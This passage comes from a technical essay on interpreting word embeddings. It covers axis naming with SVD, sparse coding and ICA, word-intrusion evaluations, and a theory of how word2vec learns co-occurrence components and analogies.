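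Windows bring up words from the same subject, whereas grammatical contexts bring up words of the same type, such as other schools or other states. The link between "florida" and "tampa" therefore appears at the top of the window-based list but not in the grammatical one. The lists can also expose processing mistakes. With grammatical contexts, the neighbours of "turing" were pauling, hotelling, heting, lessing and hamming. Levy and Goldberg suspect that the part-of-speech tagger mislabelled names ending in "-ing".

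A list of a word's nearest neighbours doesn't show why two words are close. To explain that, we have to split their cosine similarity into interpretable parts, which again requires interpretable axes.

### Naming the axes that SVD finds

Researchers usually name an axis by sorting the vocabulary by its value on that axis and looking for what the top words have in common. The results for SVD are mixed. In Murphy and colleagues' model, the axis with the largest value for "pear" has action, records, government, record and search at one end and sound, need, s, species and award at the other.

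Shin, Madotto and Fung (2018) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Interpreting Word Embeddings with Eigenvector Analysis*. They applied SVD to a table of positive PMI from Wikipedia and found that the words with the largest values on a single axis form coherent groups. In slides on that work, Saygina, Beniya and colleagues list the inverse participation ratio among its tools. This ratio indicates how many words share the weight on an axis. To calculate it, one scales the axis to length 1 and sums the fourth powers of its entries. The result is 1 if a single word has all the weight and 1/N if N words share it equally. On the musical axis of the four-word table, guitar and piano have weights of 0.71 each, which gives 0.5, or two words.

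Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, asked which rotation makes trained vectors most readable. His measure takes every pair of words, multiplies their two values on an axis by their cosine, and adds up the results. An axis scores highly if similar words have similar values on it. He proved that the total over all axes is the same for every rotation, so turning the axes can only move readability from some of them to others. SVD of the word vectors gathers as much as possible on the first axis, then as much of the remainder as possible on the second, and so on. (For word2vec there is a further reason to use these axes: models of its kind learn the leading components of a normalised co-occurrence matrix, as *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) recounts.)

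Zobnin then trained fastText twice on the Russian Wikipedia, with 100 dimensions, and compared the 50 highest and 50 lowest words on each axis. The original coordinates of the two models had little in common. After SVD, the leading axes shared many words and came in almost the same order. The later axes had nearly equal singular values, so the data did not determine their directions. In several Russian models, the leading axes picked out prepositions and conjunctions, foreign words, surnames, fairy-tale characters and words from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The agreement between the two runs partly answers the complaint that retraining scrambles everything, but only for the leading axes.

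### Why sparse and non-negative axes are easier to name

SVD chooses its axes to account for as much of the table as possible. Other methods choose axes on which most words have a value of zero. A rotation preserves the sum of the squares of a vector's numbers but changes the sum of their absolute values, which lets these methods single out one set of axes. In the four-word table, the absolute values in all the word vectors add up to 3.75 when one axis is medical and the other musical. After the 45-degree rotation they add up to 5.30, so a method that penalises this sum will turn the axes back to the medical and musical ones.

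Requiring all the numbers to be non-negative has the same effect here. "Doctor" lies exactly on one axis and "guitar" on the other, so any rotation makes one of their coordinates negative. If every word were like "therapist", with equal amounts of medicine and music, the axes could rotate somewhat before any number became negative. The requirement therefore fixes the axes only if some words belong to one topic alone.

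Murphy and colleagues combined both rules in a method they call non-negative sparse embedding. It looks for the vectors a and the matrix D that minimise

the sum over all words of ‖x − aD‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of a), with no entry of a below zero

Here x is a word's row in the input table, a is its new vector, and each row of D describes one axis. The first term measures how badly the new vectors reproduce the input, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for using an axis. The method also limits the length of the rows of D, because otherwise it could shrink a and scale up D to avoid the penalty without making the new vectors sparse.

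They built their tables from billions of words of web text and used 2,000 SVD dimensions as a stand-in for the full counts. With 1,000 axes, a word has a non-zero value on 51 of them on average, whereas SVD gives every word a value on every axis. The five largest values for "motorbike" were:

| Value | Top words on the axis |
|---|---|
| 0.69 | bike, mtb, bikes, harley, motorcycle |
| 0.35 | canoe, raft, scooter, kayak, skateboard |
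| 0.15 | sedan, dealership, dealerships, dealer, convertible |
| 0.10 | attorney, malpractice, lawyer, attorneys, lawyers |
| 0.08 | earnhardt, speedway, irl, indy, racing |

A reader can see at once that the corpus links motorbikes with cycling, leisure, car sales, lawsuits and racing. The link with lawsuits is one the reader might not have thought to look up. But the sparse model needed about 1,000 axes to match people's judgements of word similarity as well as SVD did with 200 or 300.

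That method needs the counts, which someone with only the trained vectors does not have. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) starts from the trained vectors instead. It rewrites each 300-number GloVe or word2vec vector as a weighted sum of entries from a learned list of 3,000 directions, with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. Over 90% of the weights were zero, and the new vectors did better than the old ones on most of the paper's tests, by 4.2 points on average. Each axis is easier to interpret, but a full description of a word is still long, because a GloVe word has about 270 non-zero weights (9% of 3,000), almost as many as the 300 numbers it started with.

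### Independent components

Independent component analysis (ICA) was designed to separate mixed signals, such as the voices of several people in a recording. Its first step, called whitening, centres the word vectors and rescales them so that every axis has the same spread and no two axes are correlated. The only remaining step is to choose a rotation.

Suppose that a word's position reflects many independent topics. A coordinate that mixes many topics is a sum of independent quantities, so by the central limit theorem its values tend towards a bell curve. A coordinate that follows one topic instead has most words near zero and a few far out. ICA rotates the axes until the values along each one are as far from a bell curve as possible. If the words formed a bell-shaped cloud in every direction, all rotations would look alike and the method would fail. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023)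 mention this limit in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* and report no sign of it in the vectors they studied.

One study trained word2vec with 300 dimensions on a small sample of Wikipedia, applied independent component analysis (ICA), and named each resulting axis after its top word. "Ferrari" has large values on the [cars] and [italian] axes, and "kurosawa" on [film] and [japanese]. The study also ran ICA separately on fastText vectors for seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Similar axes appeared in all seven, such as those for first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants, and meals. Because the vectors came from different corpora, these similarities are unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

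ICA also handles the stretches and shears that make ordinary cosines hard to trust. If two files differ by any invertible matrix C, whitening removes all of the difference except a rotation, which ICA then determines. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested this by matching English words to their translations, with and without randomly rotating and rescaling each language's vectors. On one dataset, ICA found the right translation 43% of the time in both conditions. A competing method, which learns from known translations but can only rotate one language's vectors onto another's, fell from 78% to 20% when the vectors were rotated and rescaled.

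Cosines computed after whitening are therefore the same whichever C training produced, so they are well defined even for a file without context vectors. Whitening is still a convention, and the cosines it gives differ from those of the original file and are not guaranteed to match the cosines between rows of the rebuilt table.

Named axes can help explain why two words are close. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) split the cosine between "ultraviolet" and "light" in GloVe, which is 0.485 after whitening, into contributions from each axis. On an axis they call [spectrum], the two words have values of 0.535 and 0.554, and the product, 0.296, is about 60% of the cosine. [chemistry] adds 0.030, and [boxing] adds 0.014, presumably because "light heavyweight" is a boxing weight class. The SVD axes give the same total,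 but as a sum of hundreds of small terms.

Small terms also arise by chance, so Yamagiwa and colleagues calculated how large the product of two words' values would be on a random axis. After a correction for testing 300 axes, this pair's product is significantly larger than expected by chance only on the [spectrum] and [chemistry] axes.

A pair score can be split in the same way if the context vectors were saved with the word vectors. Applying a matrix to the word vectors and its inverse transpose to the context vectors leaves the score unchanged, so the score of "nurse" with "hospital" can be written as a sum of terms along named axes. Centring adds one more term, which depends only on the context. This is probably the most complete reading of a specific association that the stored vectors allow.

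### Axes with the names built in

All these methods find the axes first and leave people to name them. Templeton (2020), in *Word Equations*, instead started with named vectors for 3,000 ordinary English words and 11 grammatical properties, such as plural and past tense. He then wrote every fastText vector as a weighted sum of a few of these. "Carbon" comes out as 0.79 × nitrogen + 0.30 × fossil + 0.13 × wood + 0.07 × greenhouse, plus smaller and grammatical terms. Not every term is worth interpreting. "Tornado" is mostly hurricane and typhoon, but its sum also includes tractor (0.23) and a negative amount of opium (−0.10).

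These short descriptions lose a lot of information. With about 20 non-zero numbers per word, accuracy on analogy puzzles fell from 88% to 20%, although classifiers that sort film reviews into positive and negative did slightly better with the new vectors than with the old ones. Templeton also warns that two words with similar vectors can receive very different descriptions, which makes the words harder to compare term by term.

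CUR decomposition applies the same idea to the table itself. It approximates the table as the product of three matrices, C, U and R. C consists of actual columns of the table, R consists of actual rows, and U is a small matrix that links them. For the four-word table, C could consist of the columns for hospital and concert, and R of the rows for doctor and guitar. Each word's short vector is then its hospital and concert entries in the original table, so nurse is (1, 0). If U has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, each word's approximated row is its hospital entry times doctor's row plus its concert entry times guitar's row. The result matches the original table except that the entry for nurse and patient is 1 instead of 0.

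The squared error is 1, compared with 0.38 for truncated SVD, and no choice of rows and columns could beat SVD at the same rank. But nobody has to guess what an axis means. The method needs the original table, so only people who build such files can use it.

### Whether people recognise the themes

People are good at seeing patterns in lists of words, so researchers check the names given to axes with a word-intrusion test. Murphy and colleagues took the five top words on an axis and added an intruder, a word that ranks in the bottom half of that axis but near the top of another. If the axis has a clear theme, the intruder is obvious, as "quickly" is in the set bathroom, closet, attic, balcony, quickly and toilet. Three paid online workers each picked the word they thought was the intruder, and the majority choice was used. Later studies used four top words and one intruder.

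| Study | Chance of a correct guess | Original or SVD axes | New axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues, 300 axes | 17% | 46% (SVD) | 92% (non-negative sparse) |
| Faruqui and colleagues | 20% | 57% | 71% (sparse) |
| Templeton | 20% | 31% | 80% (words as axes) |
| Musil and Mareček | 20% | 31% | 42% (ICA) |

In every study, the new axes scored higher than the original ones, but the scores are not comparable between studies. For example, Faruqui and colleagues tested only the axes with the most variation, which may explain why their original vectors did so well. When Templeton ran their method alongside his own, theirs scored 77% and his scored 80%, or 84% when people were shown the word that names the axis.

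The number of axes matters too. With 1,000 axes, Murphy and colleagues' score fell to 28% for SVD and 86% for the sparse method. Şenel and colleagues object more generally that the test is expensive and gives only a yes or no for each axis.

ICA scored low partly because *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (Musil and Mareček, 2022) tested both ends of every axis, and an ICA axis usually has a theme at only one end. Even perfect axes would score about 60%, with every themed end right and a fifth of the others right by luck. The paper used 512-dimensional word2vec embeddings trained mostly on news. All three annotators picked the correct intruder for 190 of the 1,024 ends with ICA and for 90 with the original coordinates. With the original coordinates, they also agreed on the same wrong word 120 times, so a shared impression that a list has a theme is weak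 evidence that it has one.

Musil and Mareček also gave a version of the test to the language model GPT-3.5. It found the intruder for 467 ends with ICA, 292 with the original coordinates and 274 with SVD axes. These results are hard to reconcile with Zobnin's theorem that rotation cannot raise total readability. After whitening, every axis gets the same score on his measure whichever way it points, but the ICA axes were far easier to read than the SVD axes, which differ from them only by a rotation. The theorem is correct, but his measure evidently misses much of what makes a list of words look coherent.

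Two runs of ICA on the same vectors mostly found the same axes. Around 360 of the 512 axes had their strongest words at one end. Musil and Mareček suspect the others are mostly noise, and ICA would produce such axes whenever it has to return more components than there are real themes.

### What a name leaves out

An intrusion test covers only the top four or five words on an axis. In Murphy and colleagues' model with 1,000 axes, an average axis has non-zero values for 1,818 words. "Nurse" could easily be far down the list on the relevant axis, where nobody has checked whether the axis's name still fits.

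Even a built-in name can be misleading. In Templeton's classifier for film reviews, the axis named "shall" counted towards a positive verdict, which seemed nonsensical. Its top words were "henceforth", "herein", "hereafter", "thereof" and "hereby", so the axis follows a formal, old-fashioned tone that angry reviewers rarely use.

Similar problems have come up with sparse autoencoders, now a standard tool for studying language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that turns a vector into a much longer one with few non-zero entries, then rebuilds the original from it. *SPINE* (2017) trained one on GloVe and word2vec vectors, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) lists work on embeddings among the forerunners of today's versions. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to the vectors that search engines use to match queries with documents.

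Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies of the method in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They consider selected top examples alone to be weak evidence for a name. A name is better supported if it predicts the values of examples that nobody used to choose it, and best supported if it also excludes near misses. For instance, "suture" and "stethoscope" should have high values on a "medical" axis even if neither was on the original list, and "lawyer" should have a low value.

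According to the survey, a zero can mislead when one concept is split over several axes or when a specialised axis absorbs part of a broader one. For example, if a model had a separate axis for children's medicine, "paediatrician" might have a zero on the general medical axis even though it is a medical term. The settings also affect how many features a model recovers. In an experiment with 128 known features, one design recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 at a time and 23.4% when it could use 50.

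Lamsiyah and colleagues add that recurring from run to run does not make a feature meaningful. In several of the settings one study tested, language models with randomised weights produced features that scored about as well for interpretability as those of trained models. Agreement between Zobnin's two models, or between two runs of ICA, likewise shows that the method finds something stable in the vectors, but not that the name given to it is accurate.

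Even if an axis is named correctly, its name gives only a topic, not the relation between two words. The values for "ferrari" on [cars] and [italian] fit a car made in Italy, a car popular in Italy or an Italian racing driver equally well. A medical axis shared by "nurse" and "hospital" does not show whether nurses work in hospitals or are treated in them. Musil and Mareček can narrow a topic by multiplying two axes. In vectors trained on fiction, sound times animals gives growl, barking and purr, while sound times doors gives click, clang and creak. The reader still has to infer that animals or doors make these sounds.

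Levy and Goldberg's grammatical contexts come closer to showing how two words are related. In their vectors, "hogwarts" scores highly with a context that means "students at". They could read this relation from the compressed vectors because they had put the grammar into the context labels before training.

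## The view that the explanation lies in the corpus and the training objective

Levy and Goldberg used different definitions of context on the same Wikipedia text, and the nearest neighbours of "florida" were cities under one definition and other states under another. People who hold the third view would look for most explanations in the corpus and in choices like this one. To find out why "nurse" is close to "hospital", they would study the co-occurrence counts and the training objective, and treat the 300 numbers per word as the result of both.

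### Short recipes and long lists of weights

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) makes this case for neural networks in general. In fewer than 100 lines of code, a programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The trained network has millions of weights. Anyone can inspect them all, but Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels able to explain how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

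On this view, the explanation lies in the corpus and the training objective because some knowledge can't be shortened. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough never to lose. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go, although people have long tried to put strong play into books. Knowledge of the world is more like Go. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns and children hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones. No formula yields these facts, so a network has to learn them from data and store them at length. The network's architecture, objective and learning rule can still be described in a few pages.

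This argument, like the similar one in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, is about a whole model, so it applies less strongly to a question about one pair of words. The recipe doesn't answer that question, because word2vec's code is the same whether the corpus describes nurses as women or as men. The answer has to come from the corpus, which Lillicrap and Kording think nobody can summarise, although they allow that someone may yet find a compact way to describe trained networks. Word vectors are an easier case than images, though, because nearly everything word2vec takes from the corpus is in a table of counts.

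Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, compares them to living things in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). Europeans believed that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was being hospitable, until biologists considered how the cuckoo's habit had evolved and saw that the bird was being exploited. A pattern in a finished network can be misread in the same way. It may be left over from early in training, like the human tailbone, and do nothing now.

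Saphra gives the example of language models in which words that are close in a sentence's grammatical structure have similar vectors. This suggests that the models represent grammar, but in "My uncle drove me to a football match", "football" and "match" might have similar vectors only because they often occur together. She finds the grammatical explanation more convincing for some models because they learn short-range patterns first, and learn long-range ones more easily when they can build them from familiar short phrases. She recommends repeating any analysis at several points during training.

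In her essay in The Gradient, Saphra also concedes that some claims about a model don't require knowing its history, such as the claim that it contains a certain kind of information. By that standard, the stored matrix alone can show that "nurse" is associated with women, but not why. Saphra told Quanta Magazine (2025) that without knowing a model's origins, "you don't understand why anything works".

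Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are more hopeful than Lillicrap and Kording about explaining the trained result too. They point out that researchers can record every weight and every update during training, so the obstacle is complexity. They expect a "learning mechanics" that would, like the physics of gases, mostly predict aggregate quantities. Lillicrap and Kording had already doubted that comparison for brains, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and brain cells are not. Words aren't interchangeable either, and an average over the vocabulary doesn't describe any particular word, such as "nurse". However, a theory of word2vec now predicts the vector of each individual word.

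### An objective that can be solved

Levy and Goldberg's equation doesn't determine which low-rank table word2vec learns. Karkada and colleagues explain why it differs from the one truncated SVD of the PMI table would give. PMI falls towards minus infinity for word pairs that rarely occur together, so a least-squares fit uses too much of its limited capacity to fit them. Their method simplifies the objective, then solves it exactly under the rank limit.

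The simplification replaces the penalty for each pair. If x is the dot product, the penalty is log(1 + e^−x) for a real pair and log(1 + e^x) for a false one. Near x = 0, these are approximately

real pair: log 2 − x/2 + x²/8

false pair: log 2 + x/2 + x²/8

At x = 1 the approximation for a real pair gives 0.318, and the true penalty is 0.313. At x = 3 it gives 0.318 again, although the true penalty has fallen to 0.049, so it is good only for modest dot products. (It is a quartic approximation, because x is itself made of products of two vector entries, and x² therefore multiplies four of them.)

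Now take one pair of words that occurs a times for real and b times among the false pairs. The simplified penalty is smallest when x = 2(a − b)/(a + b). With one false pair per real one, a is proportional to P(w, c) and b to P(w) × P(c), which gives the target that Karkada and colleagues call M*:

M*(w, c) = [ P(w, c) − P(w)P(c) ] / ( ½ × [ P(w, c) + P(w)P(c) ] )

The numerator is how often the pair occurs minus how often it would occur by chance. The denominator is the average of those two quantities. In the earlier example, "nurse" and "hospital" occurred together ten times as often as expected by chance, so their value is 2 × 9/11 = 1.64.

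| How often the pair occurs | PMI | M* |
|---|---|---|
| never | −∞ | −2 |
| half as often as chance predicts | −0.69 | −0.67 |
| as often as chance predicts | 0 | 0 |
| twice as often | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 10 times as often | 2.30 | 1.64 |
| 100 times as often | 4.61 | 1.96 |
| 1,000 times as often | 6.91 | 2.00 |

The two measures are nearly equal for pairs that occur about as often as chance predicts. M* always lies between −2 and 2, so no single cell can dominate the fit. Unlike positive PMI, it also records when two words occur together less often than chance predicts, but it gives almost the same value to a pair at 100 times the chance rate as to one at 1,000 times.

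Summed over all pairs, the simplified objective equals a constant plus a weighted sum of squared errors, (x − M*)² for each pair. The weight is larger for pairs that turn up more often, whether as real or false pairs. When the weights are unequal, finding the best low-rank table is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Karkada and colleagues therefore assume that training cancels the weights by counting common pairs less, so that all errors matter equally. word2vec already does something similar by randomly skipping common words. Its formula keeps a word that makes up 5% of the text only about 16% of the time.

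They also give each word one vector, which serves both as word vector and as context vector. The task is then to find vectors whose dot products with one another come as close as possible to M* in total squared error, and Eckart and Young's theorem supplies the answer. M* is symmetric, so each layer of its decomposition has the same weights for rows as for columns. These weights form an eigenvector, and the number that multiplies the layer is its eigenvalue. The k-th number in the vector for word w is

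(weight of w in eigenvector k) × √(eigenvalue k)

for the d largest eigenvalues. Every other solution is a rotation of this one. The stretches and shears that made cosines arbitrary are no longer possible, and the counts alone fix the cosine of any two words.

### One component after another

A minimum of the objective is of interest only if training gets there. Karkada and colleagues follow the vectors from tiny random starting values. While they are still tiny, they turn to line up with the leading eigenvectors. After that each component grows independently of the others, along an S-shaped curve, from a small starting size s² to its eigenvalue λ. The time this takes is about

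τ = (1/λ) × ln(λ / s²)

which is when the component reaches half its final size. With a starting size of 0.0001, components with eigenvalues of 2, 1 and 0.5 get there at times 4.95, 9.21 and 17.03. The same solution gives the share of its final size that each has reached at those moments:

| Time | λ = 2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.95 | 50% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 9.21 | 100% | 50% | 2% |
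| 17.03 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The model finishes learning the strongest component before it has properly begun to learn the weakest. Saxe and others found this pattern in 2014 in simple networks that learn from labelled examples, and Simon and colleagues describe it as a consistent finding of many later analyses. The word2vec result extends the pattern to a task on ordinary text, without special assumptions about the data.

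Stopping training early therefore has the same effect as giving each word fewer numbers, because both keep only the leading components. A model with 100 numbers per word resembles a larger model stopped partway, so researchers can study how an association develops during training by comparing finished models of different sizes.

In real word2vec, the components mix somewhat as they grow. To find out which simplification removes the mixing, Karkada and colleagues tested each one separately on 41 million words of news and contemporary American English. The quartic approximation hardly changed how the components grew. The equal weighting produced the clean separation, but without the quartic approximation the vectors kept growing late in training.

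### The test on Wikipedia

The main experiment used 1.58 million English Wikipedia articles with 2 billion words in total. It covered the 10,000 most frequent words, with 200 numbers for each. Karkada and colleagues compared ordinary word2vec with a model trained on the simplified objective, and with vectors that they calculated directly from the counts without any training. The MEN test, like WordSim-353, uses word pairs that people have rated:

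| Method | Analogies correct | MEN similarity test | WordSim-353 similarity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Training on the simplified objective | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| Direct factorisation of M* | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| SVD of positive PMI | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| SVD of PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

Building M* and factorising it takes about ten minutes on a home computer's graphics card, and the resulting vectors score within two points of word2vec on analogies. This is the best evidence for this view, because the counts and a formula derived from the objective do almost everything that training does. The objective matters as well as the corpus, since all five rows start from the same text but their analogy scores range from 8.4% to 66.3% depending on the target.

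M* is clearly better than positive PMI for relations, but its advantage mostly disappears on word similarity, and positive PMI does slightly better on WordSim-353. Someone who only wants to know whether "nurse" and "doctor" are alike has little reason to prefer one to the other.

Karkada and colleagues listed the words closest to each component to see what it represents. The first word2vec component is close to "jones", "scott", "gary" and "frank", the second to "government", "council" and "national", and the third to "adjacent", "located" and "built". They interpret these as biography, government and geography, which are common subjects on Wikipedia. The simplified model's first three components are nearly the same. With SVD of positive PMI, the first two components correspond to personal names and the third to government. The eleventh word2vec component is about combat, but the hundredth,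 with "il", "northern", "di", "worker" and "laid", has no clear meaning.

The theory explains why these axes exist and why they come in this order, but a person still has to name them by reading lists of words, with all the risks of that method. The order also depends on the corpus, so biography would presumably not come first in a collection of hospital records.

### Where analogies come from

A named relation needs more explanation than a topic does. The vector for "went" minus the vector for "going" points in roughly the same direction as the corresponding difference for other verbs, although the training objective doesn't include analogies. Karkada and colleagues examined these difference vectors for each type of relation in the standard analogy test, with about 30 word pairs per relation.

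Each relation is spread over several components. A few leading components account for most of what the differences have in common. For the verbs, many of these relate to history or change over time, which suits a past tense. Many other components contribute noise that varies from pair to pair. The evidence for this comes from random matrix theory. If the 30 differences were unrelated, the eigenvalues of the table of their dot products would follow a known curve. The actual eigenvalues follow it except for one much larger one, which corresponds almost entirely to the average difference vector. Each pair's difference therefore looks like one shared direction plus random noise.

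The ratio of this outlier to the average eigenvalue measures how clearly the relation stands out. As the model adds components, the ratio first rises and then falls, because the later components bring more noise than signal. Relations with a higher peak ratio tend to get higher analogy scores.

Analogy scores often stay high even after the ratio has fallen, because extra components move all the words further apart. "Tokyo" can still be the nearest word to "Japan" plus "Paris" minus "France" even though it is now further from that sum. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the direction is accurate. The noise also makes the single difference "woman" minus "man" a poor direction for gender. An average over many such pairs should be better, since the noise partly cancels.

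This leaves open why the differences share a direction at all. Researchers have proposed several theories since 2014. In one, the analogy follows if the ratio of a word's probability of appearing near "king" to its probability of appearing near "queen" equals the corresponding ratio for "man" and "woman", for every word, provided that the vectors reproduce PMI exactly. *What the Vec?* (2019) related meaning to interactions between rows of the PMI table. Another theory models text as a random walk through a hidden space in which words are spread evenly in all directions. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, object that an even spread would make the leading eigenvalues of the PMI table equal, whereas on Wikipedia they vary widely.

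Their own model describes each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not, and feminine or masculine. Each attribute affects independently how often two words co-occur. In the simplest version, sharing an attribute multiplies the chance rate by 1 + s and differing on it multiplies the rate by 1 − s, where s is the attribute's strength. Let royalty have a strength of 0.5 and gender 0.2. "King" and "queen" agree on royalty and differ on gender, so they occur together 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as often as chance predicts. The full table is:

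| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| queen | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| man | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| woman | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Dividing the row for "king" by the row for "queen" gives 1.5, 0.67, 1.5, 0.67. Dividing "man" by "woman" gives the same four numbers, because royalty cancels and only gender is left. PMI is the logarithm of these entries, and logarithms turn ratios into differences, so in the PMI table "king" minus "queen" equals "man" minus "woman" exactly. Without the logarithms, the two differences are not equal. In the "man" column, for instance, "king" minus "queen" is 0.2 and "man" minus "woman" is 0.6.

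Compression preserves this equality if it keeps enough components. Korchinski and colleagues prove that with d attributes the PMI table needs at most d + 1 components, each a simple combination of attributes. They also work through this four-word case with only a few components. Apart from a component that is the same for every word, the first to appear is royalty, the stronger attribute. At that point "king" and "queen" have identical vectors, and so do "man" and "woman". The next component adds gender and separates the words in each pair. Whether the compressed table contains a gender direction therefore depends on how strongly gender affects which words occur together, compared with the other influences.

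In an extended version of the model, a word can be neutral on an attribute, in which case it occurs equally often with words from either side. "Nurse" would be neutral on gender in a corpus where masculine and feminine words appeared equally often around it. If feminine words were more common around it, its vector would shift towards the feminine side.

### Associations without shared sentences

The attribute model also accounts for the surprising finding, made in 2020, that masculine–feminine analogies still work after researchers remove every direct pairing such as "king" with "queen" or "man" with "woman" from the corpus. Korchinski and colleagues repeated the test on Wikipedia counts for each type of relation in the analogy benchmark, which has 19,544 puzzles in 13 families. Accuracy hardly fell when they erased the associations between the paired words.

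Eight attributes give 256 possible words and a table of 65,536 cells. Only 128 pairs of words differ solely in gender, and they occupy 256 cells, or 0.4% of the table. Erasing those cells can change any eigenvalue by an amount on the order of 16, while the attributes' eigenvalues are on the order of 256. The evidence for the relation lies in the other 99.6% of cells, for example in how often "king" and "queen" each appear near "he", "she", "actor" and "actress".

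Analogies in the model are also robust to removing words and adding noise. Korchinski and colleagues started with 12 attributes and kept a random 15% of the words, which leaves about 2% of the table. They then added random noise to the remaining entries. Analogies still worked very well once the vectors had about as many components as there were attributes.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* reports the same robustness for the months of the year. On Wikipedia, how often two months co-occur depends mostly on how far apart they are in the calendar. The paper proves that a table with this property gives vectors arranged in a loop, with January next to December. At moderate numbers of components, the loop remained even when every cell for a pair of months was set to the value expected by chance. The time of year also affects how often many other words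 appear, and the leading components come from all of those words together.

Two words can have similar vectors because of sentences that never contain both. The co-occurrence counts explain why the vectors for January and February are similar, which supports the third view, although nobody could have found that explanation by looking up the one cell for that pair. The view is weakened, however, because the explanation involves a large part of the vocabulary and doesn't give the owner of the file a list of sentences to read.

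Attributes in real language are not fully independent. "Queen" is also a chess piece and a rock band, and neither meaning follows from being royal and female. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, calculate what such interactions do in a simple linear network that learns about coloured shapes. They compare the difference between a red square and a red circle with the difference between a blue square and a blue circle. At the end of training, the cosine of the two differences is

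(1 − √(ν₁ν₂)) / (1 + √(ν₁ν₂))

where ν₁ and ν₂ give the strength of the interaction between shape and colour relative to shape itself, in the inputs and in the targets. If both are 0.25, the cosine is 0.6. If either is zero, it is 1, and the analogy is perfect. The size of the random starting values determines how high the cosine gets during training. This network learns from labelled examples, so the formula doesn't apply directly to word2vec, but it suggests why real difference vectors are only roughly parallel.

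Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes that depend on other attributes. The model also takes the attributes as given. It explains why a gender direction would exist if gender acted independently on co-occurrence, but whether gender does so in a particular corpus has to be measured.

### How far the solution applies to word2vec

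The theory of Karkada and colleagues describes a simplified model, and the main evidence that it applies to word2vec is the close match in experiments. They fully prove that the leading eigenvectors minimise the simplified objective, but their account of how training gets there from random starting values is incomplete. It drops terms that become small, and they only conjecture that this step can be made rigorous. The mathematics also assumes infinitely small updates, each based on the whole corpus, but the predictions still matched the results well in experiments that used ordinary updates on batches of 100,000 pairs.

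The assumption of equal weighting departs further from how word2vec is trained. word2vec oversamples rare words as false contexts, so it treats words and contexts unequally, which the assumption doesn't allow. For unequal weights in general, M* is still the target, but nobody knows which low-rank approximation of it training finds.

The tests were also small. A vocabulary of 10,000 words covers 87% of the running text but only 53% of the analogy puzzles. The comparison left out GloVe and rare words, whose neighbours change most from one training run to the next. Explaining a file of word vectors by its training objective requires knowing which objective produced it. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) shows that GloVe, word2vec and an idealised version of word2vec without negative sampling each fit a different target matrix. GloVe also gives every word and every context a separate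 constant that its objective leaves undetermined. CBOW, the other main version of word2vec, generally has no target that can be written as a formula.

The most important restriction is that each word has only one vector. Dot products within one set of vectors can't reproduce a layer with a negative eigenvalue, which lowers the scores of pairs of words that have similar weights in it. Karkada and colleagues point out that 4,795 of their 10,000 eigenvalues are not negative, so a model with 200 components always has enough usable ones. Standard word2vec has separate context vectors, however, and *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* works out what changes when they are included.

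With separate word and context vectors, the model can store a negative layer by giving the context vectors the opposite sign. Suppose two words seldom appear near themselves or near each other, so that all four cells for them are −1. One number per vector is enough, with 1 for each word vector and −1 for each context vector. The word–context scores are then correctly −1, but the cosine of the two word vectors is 1. Comparing word vectors therefore makes the words look similar because they are rare in the same contexts. In the full solution, the dot products between word vectors match M* with every negative eigenvalue made positive.

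Separate context vectors also allow the stretches and shears again, but the training procedure restricts them. For each coordinate, take the sum of the squared entries of all the word vectors, minus the same sum for the context vectors. If the updates are small enough, training never changes this difference, and the same holds for products of two different coordinates. If both sets of vectors start near zero, the difference therefore stays near zero. In the four-word example of doctors and guitars, the sums are 1.62 and 2 for both the original word vectors and the original context vectors. After the shear, they are 3.62 and 2 for the words but 1.62 and 3.62 for the contexts. A run that starts near zero could not end at the sheared vectors, even though they fit the data just as well. This probably explains why Rettenmeier's 128 training runs on Wikipedia agreed so closely on the cosine of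 "cat" and "dog" when the objective allowed almost any value.

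## Whether compression preserves individual associations

The three views imply different effects of compression. If the stored matrix is readable, the vectors should preserve a link between "nurse" and "hospital" in the corpus at roughly the right strength. If the vectors depend on the whole table, there is less reason to expect compression to preserve any single cell. The four-word table gives some support to both views, since compressing it to two components preserved its musical half but changed its medical half.

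### The error at a single entry

Truncated SVD drops all but the first d layers of a table, so the error at any one entry is whatever the dropped layers contributed there:

original entry − compressed entry = sum over the dropped layers of (singular value × row weight × column weight)

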